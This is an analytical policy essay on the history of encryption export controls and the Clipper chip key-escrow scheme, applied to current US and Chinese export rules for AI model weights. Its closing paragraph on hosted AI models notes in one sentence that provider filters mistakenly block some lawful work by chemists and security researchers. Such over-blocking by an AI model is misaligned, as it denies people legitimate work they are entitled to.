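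The attacker needs control of some part of the network between the user and the website. When the browser opens a connection, the attacker replaces its message with a request for export-grade encryption, and the website sends a 512-bit key. A bug in Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome made them accept this key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker factors the key and can then read and change the traffic between the browser and the website. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the price of factoring a 512-bit key at about $100.

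Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues scanned the public internet daily from the University of Michigan. According to Adrian, 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trust were at risk on 3 March 2015, the day the attack became public. The share fell to 6.5% within a week and 1.8% after a year.

One of the vulnerable servers supplied code to the online voting system of New South Wales, the most populous Australian state. An attacker could have used it to compromise the voting system, according to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015). The election began less than two weeks after the disclosure.

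The second attack, Logjam, exploits a flaw in the protocol itself and targets a different method of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman. Both sides calculate with a large prime number, which the export rules limited to 512 bits. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it on every site with the same prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 92% of the popular sites with the export setting used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

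In March 2015, 539,000 of the million most popular sites offered encrypted connections, and 8.4% of those, or about 45,000, supported the export setting. Among all servers with trusted certificates, the share was 4.9%. Some sites kept export settings even after this publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) gave some sites its lowest grade partly because they accepted insecure ciphers, and at least 80% of the sites with that fault still supported export-grade ones.

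These percentages measure how many servers were vulnerable, not how many were exploited. Browser makers, protocol designers and operators who never turned the old settings off were also partly to blame, but nobody would have built those settings without the export rules. The forecasts made in the 1990s went no further than 2002, so they could not include this harm.

### What officials wanted and what they got

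Officials said that without the controls, terrorists, spies and criminals would be much harder to stop. In a classified 1992 report quoted in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. Reinsch told the Senate in 1996 that a bill to lift the controls would "pose real risks to the safety of Americans".

Intelligence agencies also wanted the controls because much of their work began with searching large volumes of unencrypted traffic for the few messages worth reading. The National Research Council explained that this search would become vastly harder if most people encrypted their traffic, even with 40-bit keys. An agency that can break one 40-bit message in seconds still lacks the computing power to break a hundred million of them to find the ones that matter. The controls could therefore be useful even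 if a determined enemy still got strong encryption, as long as they delayed the spread of default encryption in ordinary software.

There is fair evidence that export controls slowed the spread of encryption. The National Research Council judged them "reasonably effective" at containing exports of American encryption hardware, though less so for software, and thought they had appreciably slowed encryption's spread worldwide. The Commerce Department also found that American and foreign export controls were slowing the growth of the encryption market. The controls had little effect on people prepared to order a program from Finland, but far more people used whatever came with their computer, and the controls did affect them.

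The National Research Council's committee could judge the classified evidence better than most critics of the controls, since 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. It recommended that the government progressively relax the controls but not eliminate them. It wanted the government to make 56-bit DES encryption easy to export immediately. It would have let approved companies have stronger encryption if they agreed to hand over decrypted data in response to a lawful request. It also opposed any law against using encryption within the United States.

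The committee accepted that the change would mean losing some intelligence. It thought the agencies would eventually lose much of it whatever the government did, because knowledge of encryption spreads easily across borders. It expected the remaining controls to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. It also expected many of the most interesting foreign targets to avoid American encryption anyway. And if American companies lost the world market, foreign products with even stronger encryption might replace theirs, which would be worse for American intelligence agencies than a world that used DES.

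### Breadth of use and foreign competition

The Commerce and NSA study covered two kinds of product that nearly separate the effect of market size from that of foreign competition. General-purpose software had very many users but few foreign competitors in 1995, and its American makers lost few sales. Dedicated security software had a much smaller market, with competitors in Britain, Germany and Israel, and controls confined many of its American makers to their home market. Sellers' losses therefore seem to have come mainly from foreign competition.

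Users lost mainly because encryption had so many uses. Someone abroad with a 40-bit browser had poor protection either way, but was worse off if no foreign company sold stronger encryption. Foreign competition therefore reduced the loss to users, but increased the loss to American sellers. In the earlier inequality, it lowered both v and e.

The dollar estimates mostly count lost sales, so they mostly measure the effect of competition. Apart from the Economic Strategy Institute's allowance for weaker confidence in online commerce, they leave out what users lost: privacy abroad, stronger products at home, and later the security of the sites exposed to FREAK and Logjam. Nobody has put a dollar value on those losses, so any percentage split between competition and breadth of use would not be credible. I estimate that competition explains most of the measured loss and that breadth of use explains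 most of the unmeasured loss.

Foreign competition also cost American companies more because encryption was a small part of so many products. A foreign company that won a customer with a longer key could go on to sell that customer an entire banking system, as Brokat did. If only armies and embassies had used encryption, 805 foreign products would have cost American companies just some sales of cipher machines.

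## Exempting what is already widely available

Refusing to license an American encryption product achieved little when the customer could order something similar from Germany or Finland. Governments can avoid such refusals through classification by availability, which means setting the level of control according to what people can already get elsewhere as well as what the item can do. In the inequality, e is close to zero for a restriction on something everyone can get from another supplier, so officials can drop the restriction without estimating anything else.

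In 1996 the American president refused to base encryption export limits on foreign competition, but by 2000 his administration was exempting almost any encryption product on sale to the general public.

### From key length to retail sale

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which gave the Commerce Department control of encryption exports. The Export Administration Act of 1979 would normally have required the department to consider foreign availability and sometimes to lift controls because of it, but the order made those provisions inapplicable to encryption. Clinton reasoned that exports could harm national security even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad, and that nobody could argue about availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The secretary of commerce could still consider whether foreign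 products were available, but was not required to lift controls or grant licenses if they were.

The first reason is better than it looks, because the intelligence agencies cared more about what ordinary people used by default than about what a determined spy could order from abroad. The second reason is harder to defend, because it left companies with no way to challenge an official who was wrong about the foreign market.

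A Commerce Department rule of December 1998 still controlled encryption exports mainly by key length and type of customer. It let companies export 56-bit products almost anywhere after a review, and stronger ones to banks, insurers, medical users and online merchants in selected countries. In the same month the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the Cryptography Note, which exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. In January 2000 the department removed the key-length limit for retail products, though it still reviewed each product once and barred exports to a few embargoed countries. The Wassenaar members dropped their 64-bit limit that December, and the US regulations followed in 2002.

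Retail sale is a different test from foreign availability. A program that millions of people buy from an American company passes the retail test even if no foreign company makes anything comparable, because the American company's own sales make it widely available. The 1996 order stayed in force. The January 2025 framework on AI exports, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, still lists it among the legal authorities for the export regulations.

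### Classifying one program

Each Wassenaar member applies the Cryptography Note through its own regulations. British officials set out their reading in *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018). Suppose a company sells a $40 backup program that encrypts a customer's files with a 256-bit key before uploading them. The company's lawyer would work through these steps:

1. **Find the entry.** Encryption hardware falls under entry 5A002 of the control list and software under 5D002. Export Law Blog quotes the threshold as "in excess of 56 bits" for a symmetric key, the kind that both locks and unlocks the data. The program is well over it.
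2. **Look at how the company sells it.** Anyone can buy the program online, from stock, at a posted price, and it interests a wide range of people. A standard licence agreement makes no difference.
3. **Ask whether the user can easily change the encryption.** Customers can turn it off or choose between 128 and 256 bits from a fixed menu. Both are acceptable, because customers cannot add a cipher of their own.
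4. **Ask who installs it.** A member of the public can do so with the instructions supplied. A helpline doesn't count as substantial support.
5. **Keep the technical details ready.** The licensing authority may ask for them to check the earlier answers.

The program passes, so entry 5D002 no longer covers it. In Britain it needs no licence unless another list, a sanction or a catch-all control applies. In the United States it moves to 5D992.c, a less strict entry under which only a few destinations are restricted. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *EAR CCL Category 5 Part 2 Update List* (2016) confirms that the mass-market entries remained after that year's rewrite of the encryption rules.

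Small commercial changes would reverse the result. If the company lets customers plug in their own cipher, the program fails step 3. A version that interests only radiologists probably fails step 2, though a general-purpose tablet marketed to hospitals can pass. The program also fails step 2 if the company quotes a price only after talking to the customer, but a high price alone doesn't make it fail. All of these versions have the same cipher and give a criminal the same protection.

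A product that doesn't qualify for the exemption can usually still be exported. Licence Exception ENC, in section 740.17 of the US regulations, covers most exports of encryption to private customers. For sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment, the company must first file a classification request and, for many destinations, wait 30 days. Some sales to foreign governments need a licence. The paperwork has shrunk since 2010, when the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring companies to file a second copy of their requests with a reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. In 2021 it amended the exception again, and makers of most mass-market products no longer had to file a yearly report.

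### Public source code

Source code generally doesn't meet the conditions of the Cryptography Note because the user can edit it. *Notice to exporters 2018/07* adds that a product isn't exempt from control just because it uses a public algorithm or a free software library. Officials classify the finished product separately from its components.

Under section 742.15 of the US regulations, published encryption source code that anyone can obtain without restriction falls outside the export rules. From 2000, authors had to email the government the code's web address. Since 2021, only those who use non-standard cryptography have had to do so.

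Before 2000, American officials in practice treated source code printed in a book as free speech but controlled the export of the same code on a disk. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, used this difference in 1997 by printing its source code as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program legally outside the United States, so the rule delayed PGP only for as long as the scanning took. Lawsuits over whether code is protected speech added to the pressure to change the rule.

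Users can fine-tune a large model's weights, much as they can edit source code, so the weights would fail a test modelled on step 3. They would probably fail step 4 too, because the British guidance excludes products that need specialist cooling or power supplies, and a model with two trillion weights needs a rack of data-centre chips. A strict mass-market test would therefore exempt small models that run on a laptop but not large ones, even if thousands of companies had already downloaded them. The United States and China both chose instead to exempt published weights, whatever hardware they need.

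### Satellite pictures

Commercial satellite imagery is another case in which the same product serves farmers, insurers and foreign armies. An American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a Commerce Department agency, to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. Since July 2020 NOAA has placed each system in a tier by comparing its raw pictures with those already on the market:

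| Tier | What others already sell | What the licence allows the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign or other unlicensed sources offer substantially the same pictures | Enforce the basic conditions that apply to everyone |
| 2 | Only American licensees offer substantially the same pictures | Also order the company to limit its operations, for example during a war |
| 3 | Nobody offers them | Also impose temporary conditions for a year, which it can extend to three years |

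The difference between the first two tiers follows from e. The government can stop all the companies that take a certain picture at once if they are all American, but if a French company also takes it, the American companies' customers will just buy from the French company.

The top tier covers capabilities that no one has sold before, which a pure availability test would leave out. Its special conditions give the armed forces up to three years to hide what the new pictures would show, then lapse even if no competitor has appeared. NOAA removed dozens of these conditions in August 2023.

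This works partly because satellite pictures go out of date. If NOAA puts a satellite in too low a tier, it can tighten the rules later and stop the company from selling new pictures, and last year's pictures of a moving army are of little use. Model weights published last year still run, so a similar mistake with a model is permanent.

### The American entry for model weights

Entry 4E091, which the United States created in January 2025, covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (arithmetical steps such as multiplications). The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that officials chose computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was probably the open-weight model trained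 with the most computation at the time.

The rule required companies to get a licence to send covered weights to any destination abroad, with a presumption of approval for 18 allies and partners and of denial for everyone else. Published weights needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this its general practice and cited NTIA's 2024 report. The rule also placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an app or an API.

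The threshold did move with the strongest open model. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If C is the number of operations that went into that published model, the entry covered closed models from a threshold T:

T = the larger of 10²⁶ and C

Another limit applied to companies that took published weights, trained them further and kept the result private. The new weights stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded a limit D:

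D = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × C

A quarter of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵, so both limits begin to rise when C passes 10²⁶.

| Operations used for the strongest published model (C) | Closed models need a licence from (T) | Extra training allowed on published weights (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

In the last row, a company with a closed model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations could send its weights abroad without a licence under this entry, even though the threshold started at 10²⁶. Because nobody can withdraw a model once it has been published, the threshold could only go up.

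The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the same exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones. A count of training operations fits that description only while more computation means more ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest training runs of released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in October 2026. By that estimate, no Chinese release would have moved the American threshold, even though Chinese companies had closed much of the gap in performance. A mediocre American model trained on 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence even when a better Chinese model was free to download.

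A company unsure of its position could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a classification. ArentFox Schiff reports that it could also rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It would have needed such help because the threshold depended on how much computation a competitor had used, and the competitor might never have disclosed that amount.

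None of this was tested, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before exporters had to start complying. It objected mainly that the framework burdened American companies and offended countries that faced limits on how many chips they could buy. The withdrawal therefore gives little evidence about whether a moving threshold for weights would have worked. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

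### China's Announcement 48

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes 40 additions to China's list of technologies whose export is prohibited or needs a licence, and 23 of them concern AI. A licence would be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

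- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

No released Chinese model met the first condition, according to ChinaTalk, but four had at least two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often build models that activate only a small share of their weights for each piece of text. These models take far less computation than their size suggests, so a threshold based only on operations would not cover them. A developer could stay under the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though The Straits Times reported that Alibaba planned models of five to ten trillion.

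The ranking condition is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk notes that a high place for safety, training efficiency or worldwide request volume might be enough. Wide use, which is a reason to exempt a product under the Cryptography Note, can therefore bring a model under control. When a stronger foreign model appeared, the American rule would have lifted controls on every weaker one, whereas the Chinese rule lifts them only for a model that drops out of the top ten.

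The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an app or an API without a licence, although a separate entry would prohibit models that offer services after training on China's "core data". Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that did so in its own overseas data centre might qualify for an "automatic authorization".

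The ministry has also promised automatic authorisation for open-source technology. This probably applies at a different time from the exemption for public-domain technology, which covers weights that are already public. A company about to publish a new model above the thresholds is arguably exporting it for the first time, and so may need the automatic licence. The delay would then depend on how automatic the licence is. Under the ordinary procedure, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe it, an exporter needs a letter of intent before it can begin serious negotiations. Officials have 30 business days to decide on the letter and another 15 to decide on the permit. Together that is about nine working weeks, a long time to hold back a model when competitors release new ones every few months.

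One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology, and exports already under way must be registered too. This covers sales of the technology, licences to foreign users and deals that put it under foreign control. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Comments on the draft list closed on 15 November. No final list had appeared by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the list a consultation draft.

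### One release, many models

Under the American formula, the company with the strongest published model would have set the export threshold for all its competitors, whether or not the government was ready. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every American company with a closed model below that figure could have sent its weights abroad without a licence under entry 4E091. An American company could have produced the same result by publishing such a model itself.

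The usual defence of the exemption is that the restriction had already stopped working. If a foreign army can download a model trained on 5 × 10²⁶ operations, denying it a smaller one prevents very little. This is convincing when the two models do the same things, but the formula compares only the amount of computation used to train them. A downloadable general chatbot could therefore exempt a closed model that a company had trained on biological data with similar computation, even though the chatbot might be a poor substitute for someone trying to make a pathogen. In that case, e for the biological model would still be high, but the formula would remove the control.

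How long such a control would last depends on the gap between open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the gap at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If developers of open models used as much computation as their closed rivals, a licence requirement for a new closed model would lapse after about that long. NOAA's temporary conditions on new kinds of satellite imagery last a similar time, one to three years, but they end on a date that the armed forces can plan for, whereas a competitor may release a model without warning.

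### Availability and danger

Availability affects e, the share of misuse that a restriction prevents, but it is not evidence of L, the size of the loss. A widely available item can still be dangerous. Officials can use an availability test to show that restricting a second copy of something is pointless, but not that releasing the first was wise.

A model can also be widely available without anyone having properly evaluated its risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. It looked for four kinds of evaluation suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family had all four, and most had none. Officials who used the strongest of these models as a baseline would be relying on a model whose dangers were largely unknown.

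An extreme example is Announcement 48's proposed prohibition on AI tools that generate malicious code, disguise it from detection and can attack critical infrastructure. According to Akin, the public-domain exemption applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. A company could not sell such a tool abroad while it was secret, but the prohibition would no longer apply once the tool was public. This makes some sense, because a ban cannot retrieve a published tool and would mainly obstruct the researchers who study it. The ministry would still need some way to deal with the person who published it.

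### Publishing to escape control

A developer can avoid needing a licence by publishing its model weights. Under the January 2025 framework, a company that used the licence exception to store covered weights abroad would have had to keep them on dedicated devices, in a building with windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The same company could have posted the weights on a public website without meeting any of these conditions. AGORA's copy of the guidelines says that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

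The loss of revenue limits how often companies will publish weights to escape the licence requirement. A company that has spent billions of dollars on training gives up its exclusive product when it releases the weights, which costs more than any licence application. So American companies that sell access to closed models would probably have applied for licences or kept the weights in the United States. A company loses little by publishing if it planned to do so anyway, as many Chinese developers do, or if its model is about to become obsolete.

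The Chinese draft has created a more immediate incentive. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release large models before the final list appears, because weights that are already public would be exempt. The consultation period could therefore bring forward the releases that the rule is meant to regulate, leaving less time for testing. The interim registration requirement may discourage this if it turns out to cover publication.

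Officials could reduce these problems by treating two kinds of model differently. If a model is no more capable than one already public, in the areas that worry them, they have a good reason to drop the control. For a model that would be the first of its kind, they need evidence about the model itself, as *Beyond the Binary* proposes with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and risk. They would have to get that evidence before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. In the United States, such a requirement would face much stronger constitutional objections than a licence for closed weights, because it restricts publication and not merely trade.

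## The Clipper chip and key escrow

Limits on key length left foreigners, and often Americans, with weaker encryption than they could have had. Key escrow was an attempt to give everyone strong encryption while preserving police access. A third party stores copies of the keys, and the state can use legal authority to obtain them and decrypt a particular call or file. Officials wanted v in the inequality to be small, with lawful users keeping nearly all the benefit of encryption, and e to be high, with investigators still able to listen to suspects.

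The Clinton administration announced the first key escrow scheme on 16 April 1993. AT&T had recently brought out a telephone scrambler that used DES, and the government persuaded it to build a version around the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the programme as voluntary and the conflict between privacy and wiretapping as false. According to the National Research Council, officials had also considered doing nothing, which might make wiretaps useless, and promoting weak encryption, which would leave businesses exposed. They hoped that a strong product with escrow would reduce demand for products without it.

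### A call on two Clipper phones

AT&T's device plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, explains how it worked. Denning had reviewed the secret parts of the design for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme. Suppose two drug dealers each have one of the devices and the police are tapping the line.

1. One dealer presses a button, and the devices agree on a session key, an 80-bit number for that call only. They do this by exchanging other numbers, from which an eavesdropper can't work out the key.
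2. Each chip prepares a "law enforcement access field" of 128 bits. It encrypts the session key with its unit key, an 80-bit number that no other chip has. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit check value, then encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips share.
3. The chips send each other these fields. The receiving chip checks that the field is valid but can't extract the session key from it.
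4. Skipjack, the chip's cipher, uses the session key to scramble the speech in both directions.
5. The police, who already have a court order for the wiretap, run the recording through a special decryption machine. The machine has the family key, so it can open the outer layer of the field and read the serial number.
6. The police give the serial number and proof of their authority to two escrow agents, each of which has half of the unit key. One agent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and the other was part of the Treasury. A government lawyer also has to confirm that the wiretap is lawful.
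7. Officers from both agents bring their halves on disks. The machine combines them into the unit key, recovers the session key and decrypts the call. One dealer's unit key is enough to hear both sides.
8. When the authority for the wiretap ends, the police erase the unit key and send both agents confirmation.

The two halves combine by an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match. If one half is 0110 and the other is 1101, the unit key is 1011. An agent who has only 0110 knows nothing about the unit key, because the other half could be any of 16 four-digit strings and each would give a different key. With 80 digits, a dishonest agent who has one half still faces 2⁸⁰ possible keys, as many as someone who has neither half.

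Each chip's unit key never changed, so once the two halves were combined, anyone who obtained the key could decrypt every call the chip had made or would make, including calls outside the dates on the warrant. A company raised this weakness during the public consultation. NIST replied that procedures would control the use of the key, and that future chips could add technical limits.

### Why so few people bought it

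NIST consulted on the chip in 1993 and received comments, nearly all hostile, from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. It tallied the objections in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not published the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
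| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| American companies would become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the second column mostly measures support for one campaign. A poll of 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN is better evidence of public opinion. Time (1994) reported that two-thirds considered the privacy of phone calls more important than preserving police wiretaps, and that 80% opposed the Clipper chip once the pollsters had told them about it. Although answers about a product people have just heard of depend heavily on how it is described, 80% is a large majority.

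The scheme depended on keeping Skipjack secret, because engineers who knew how the cipher worked could have built phones that used it without escrow. NIST invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. They seem to have been right, because nobody has found a practical way to break the full cipher since the NSA published it in 1998. But a bank in 1994 had to rely on their judgment, whereas any researcher had been able to try to break DES for almost two decades.

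Secrecy also tied the scheme to hardware, because NIST admitted that it was difficult to design escrow software that users couldn't tamper with. NIST expected one version of the chip to resist reverse engineering for one to four years against a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. That was a small part of the price of a $1,000 phone, but a free download couldn't include a chip. People were starting to use encryption in browsers, email and file storage, and a chip for telephone calls covered few of those uses. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found that users could in some circumstances use the chip's encryption without working escrow.

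Both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the police agencies that would ask for the keys. Walker (1994), who was developing a commercial escrow system at Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that most Americans would accept escrow if a law established it and the courts kept the keys. He expected the Clipper programme to be expensive and to yield "few if any results". His company stood to gain from a different kind of escrow, but his criticism applies regardless. Splitting a key between two departments protects against a corrupt official in one of them but does little for someone who distrusts the government as a whole.

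Foreign buyers had more reason to distrust the Clipper chip because the keys stayed in the United States. The administration let exporters sell escrowed products to most foreign customers after an initial review, but the National Research Council thought it highly unlikely that foreign governments would buy them for secure communications. Froomkin warned in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that American sales would suffer if foreign companies offered comparable products without wiretap access, as German and British companies already did.

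AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. These included four models, only two of which contained a Clipper chip, and most buyers of the Clipper-only model were government agencies. The government had planned to buy 9,000 devices. Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that most of those it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The running cost alone would be more than $1,000 a year for each of 15,000 devices, as much as the device itself cost. Officials presumably expected many more devices, and they may have spent less than NIST estimated.

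Escrow did better where the employer chose the equipment. The NSA asked for bids on 750,000 Fortezza cards, which put the same cipher and escrow system into computers, mainly for the Defense Department's messaging network.

The scheme failed because sales were poor and it could not work without wide adoption. Criminals were free to buy something else. When commenters pointed this out, NIST replied that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable. A Clipper chip would encrypt a call only to another device that accepted escrow, so if most of the country had used them, a criminal would have needed one to make an encrypted call to a bank or a travel agent. With only a few thousand in use, mostly by officials, e was close to zero.

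The remaining way to raise e was to ban the alternatives. In April 1993 the White House declined to rule this out, calling it a question for its policy review, but by February 1994 the administration had promised not to propose such a law. The 200 people who had worried about a ban had reason to, because three years later the FBI director, Louis Freeh, pressed Congress for domestic controls and a House committee approved a bill that included them. The bill never became law.

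### Export relief in return for a spare key

In 1995 the administration offered to let exporters sell software with 64-bit keys as easily as 40-bit software if it included key escrow. Under the draft criteria, the encryption would not work until the user had deposited the key with an agent certified by the American government, or by a foreign government that had an agreement with it. The product also had to block communication with any copy in which someone had disabled the escrow. A company in Paris would therefore have had to deposit its keys with an approved agent before it could send an encrypted message with the software.

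The October 1996 offer for 56-bit products required less at the start, because a company only had to promise to develop key recovery. Officials now preferred the term "key recovery", which covered designs where nobody stored users' keys. In one such design, the sender's program encrypts the session key a second time with the public key of a "data recovery centre" and attaches the result to the message. The centre stores only its own private key. Police with a valid order send the attachment to the centre, which returns only that message's session key. This fixes the main weakness of the Clipper unit key, but the centre's private key can decrypt every customer's attachments.

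Some businesses wanted such systems so that they could still read their records, such as accounts, if the employee who encrypted them died or quit. The National Research Council noted that banks had bought systems with this ability for years. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes one in which users chose their own commercial escrow agents and could change their keys. But businesses didn't need to store keys for phone calls, which were what the FBI most wanted, because they could call again if they lost a key.

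Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, found a compromise for the foreign edition of Notes, its email and document-sharing program. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had described the general idea, partial key escrow, at a NIST workshop in September 1995. From early 1996 the foreign edition used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to each message. The agency could recover those 24 bits and had to search only for the other 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64.

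By luck, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine found its 56-bit key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities. On average it would have needed more than three years to find a 64-bit key and about six seconds to find a 40-bit one. Foreign customers therefore got much better protection against criminals and competitors than from a plain 40-bit product, but almost none against the NSA if it was interested in a particular message. The remaining 40 bits did slow bulk searches. At six seconds each, a hundred million messages would have occupied one such machine for about 19 years.

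Lotus had announced the arrangement, but many customers missed it. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were using the program without knowing that an American intelligence agency had part of their keys. The Swedes were hardly worse off than they would have been with a 40-bit product, but they were still angry, which suggests that buyers care who holds a spare key as well as how much it weakens the product.

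American diplomats also tried to persuade other countries to adopt key escrow, since a system confined to the United States would push customers towards foreign suppliers. In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, issued guidelines on cryptography that left development to the market and did not endorse escrow. The administration had dropped the key-recovery condition by January 2000, when it relaxed the export rules for retail products. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw the new rules as a victory. NIST formally withdrew its long-obsolete *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) in October 2015.

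### The case against exceptional access

Eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, set out the technical objections in *The Risks of Key Recovery* (1997). They examined the government's requirements rather than a particular product. The government wanted access to calls as well as stored files, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within about two hours of a request. They argued that any system meeting these requirements would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without them.

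Their reasoning was partly about scale. A company can keep spare keys for its own files in a safe and open it only occasionally. A national system would have to serve thousands of products, thousands of police agencies and many millions of users. Its staff would have to distinguish real court orders from forged ones at any hour, quickly enough to meet the deadline. Each escrow agent would also hold a collection of keys worth more to a thief or a foreign spy than any single user's secrets.

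Fifteen experts, including most of the original group, returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when American and British officials were again asking for access. By then many services used forward secrecy, in which a program creates a new key for each session and destroys it afterwards. A thief who breaks into a phone today therefore can't decrypt calls recorded last year. An access requirement conflicts with this because someone must remain able to recover old keys. Access features also add complexity, and they are hard to test because they are supposed to work in secret.

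"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) raised a political problem that the Clipper designers had mostly avoided by concentrating on American phones. If a messaging company gives the FBI access, the Chinese and Russian governments will demand it too. The company then has to accept each government's warrants or leave that country's market.

Law-enforcement officials replied that the experts had counted only one side's losses. American judges authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, about three-quarters of them in drug cases, after finding good reason for each. James Comey, the director of the FBI, told senators in July 2015 that encryption increasingly left investigators with court orders they couldn't carry out. He accepted that strong encryption was valuable, but doubted that technology companies had tried hard enough to combine it with lawful access. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, argued in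 2017 that companies already managed similar risks. For example, they protect the central keys that approve software updates, and recover data for employers when staff forget their passwords.

Rosenstein's examples show that an organisation can guard a powerful key, but not that it can use one safely for thousands of outsiders. A company signs an update a few times a month with a few trusted employees present, but it would have to answer police requests every day from officers it had never met.

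There is better evidence about wiretap systems than about escrow. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful-interception feature in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The Clipper system provides almost no evidence about abuse, because by mid-1994 its escrow agents had never released a working key. The experts therefore have a strong case that access systems create new risks, but a weaker basis for saying how often those risks would cause harm. Comey's side similarly had plenty of individual cases but no reliable count of the crimes that access would have solved.

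### Hosted AI models

The nearest equivalent for AI is hosted access with monitoring. The public can use a powerful model for almost anything, and the company that runs it watches for misuse. Like the Clipper scheme, this is meant to keep N × v low without giving up e.

A Clipper phone belonged to its buyer, though, while the user of a hosted model has only an account. The escrow agents could help the police listen to calls, but they could not disable the phone or refuse to connect a call. When Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026, every customer lost them, including those who had done nothing wrong. A provider can also refuse a single request, so hosted access can prevent some harm that escrow would only help to investigate. However, the provider's filters also mistakenly block some lawful work by chemists and security researchers.

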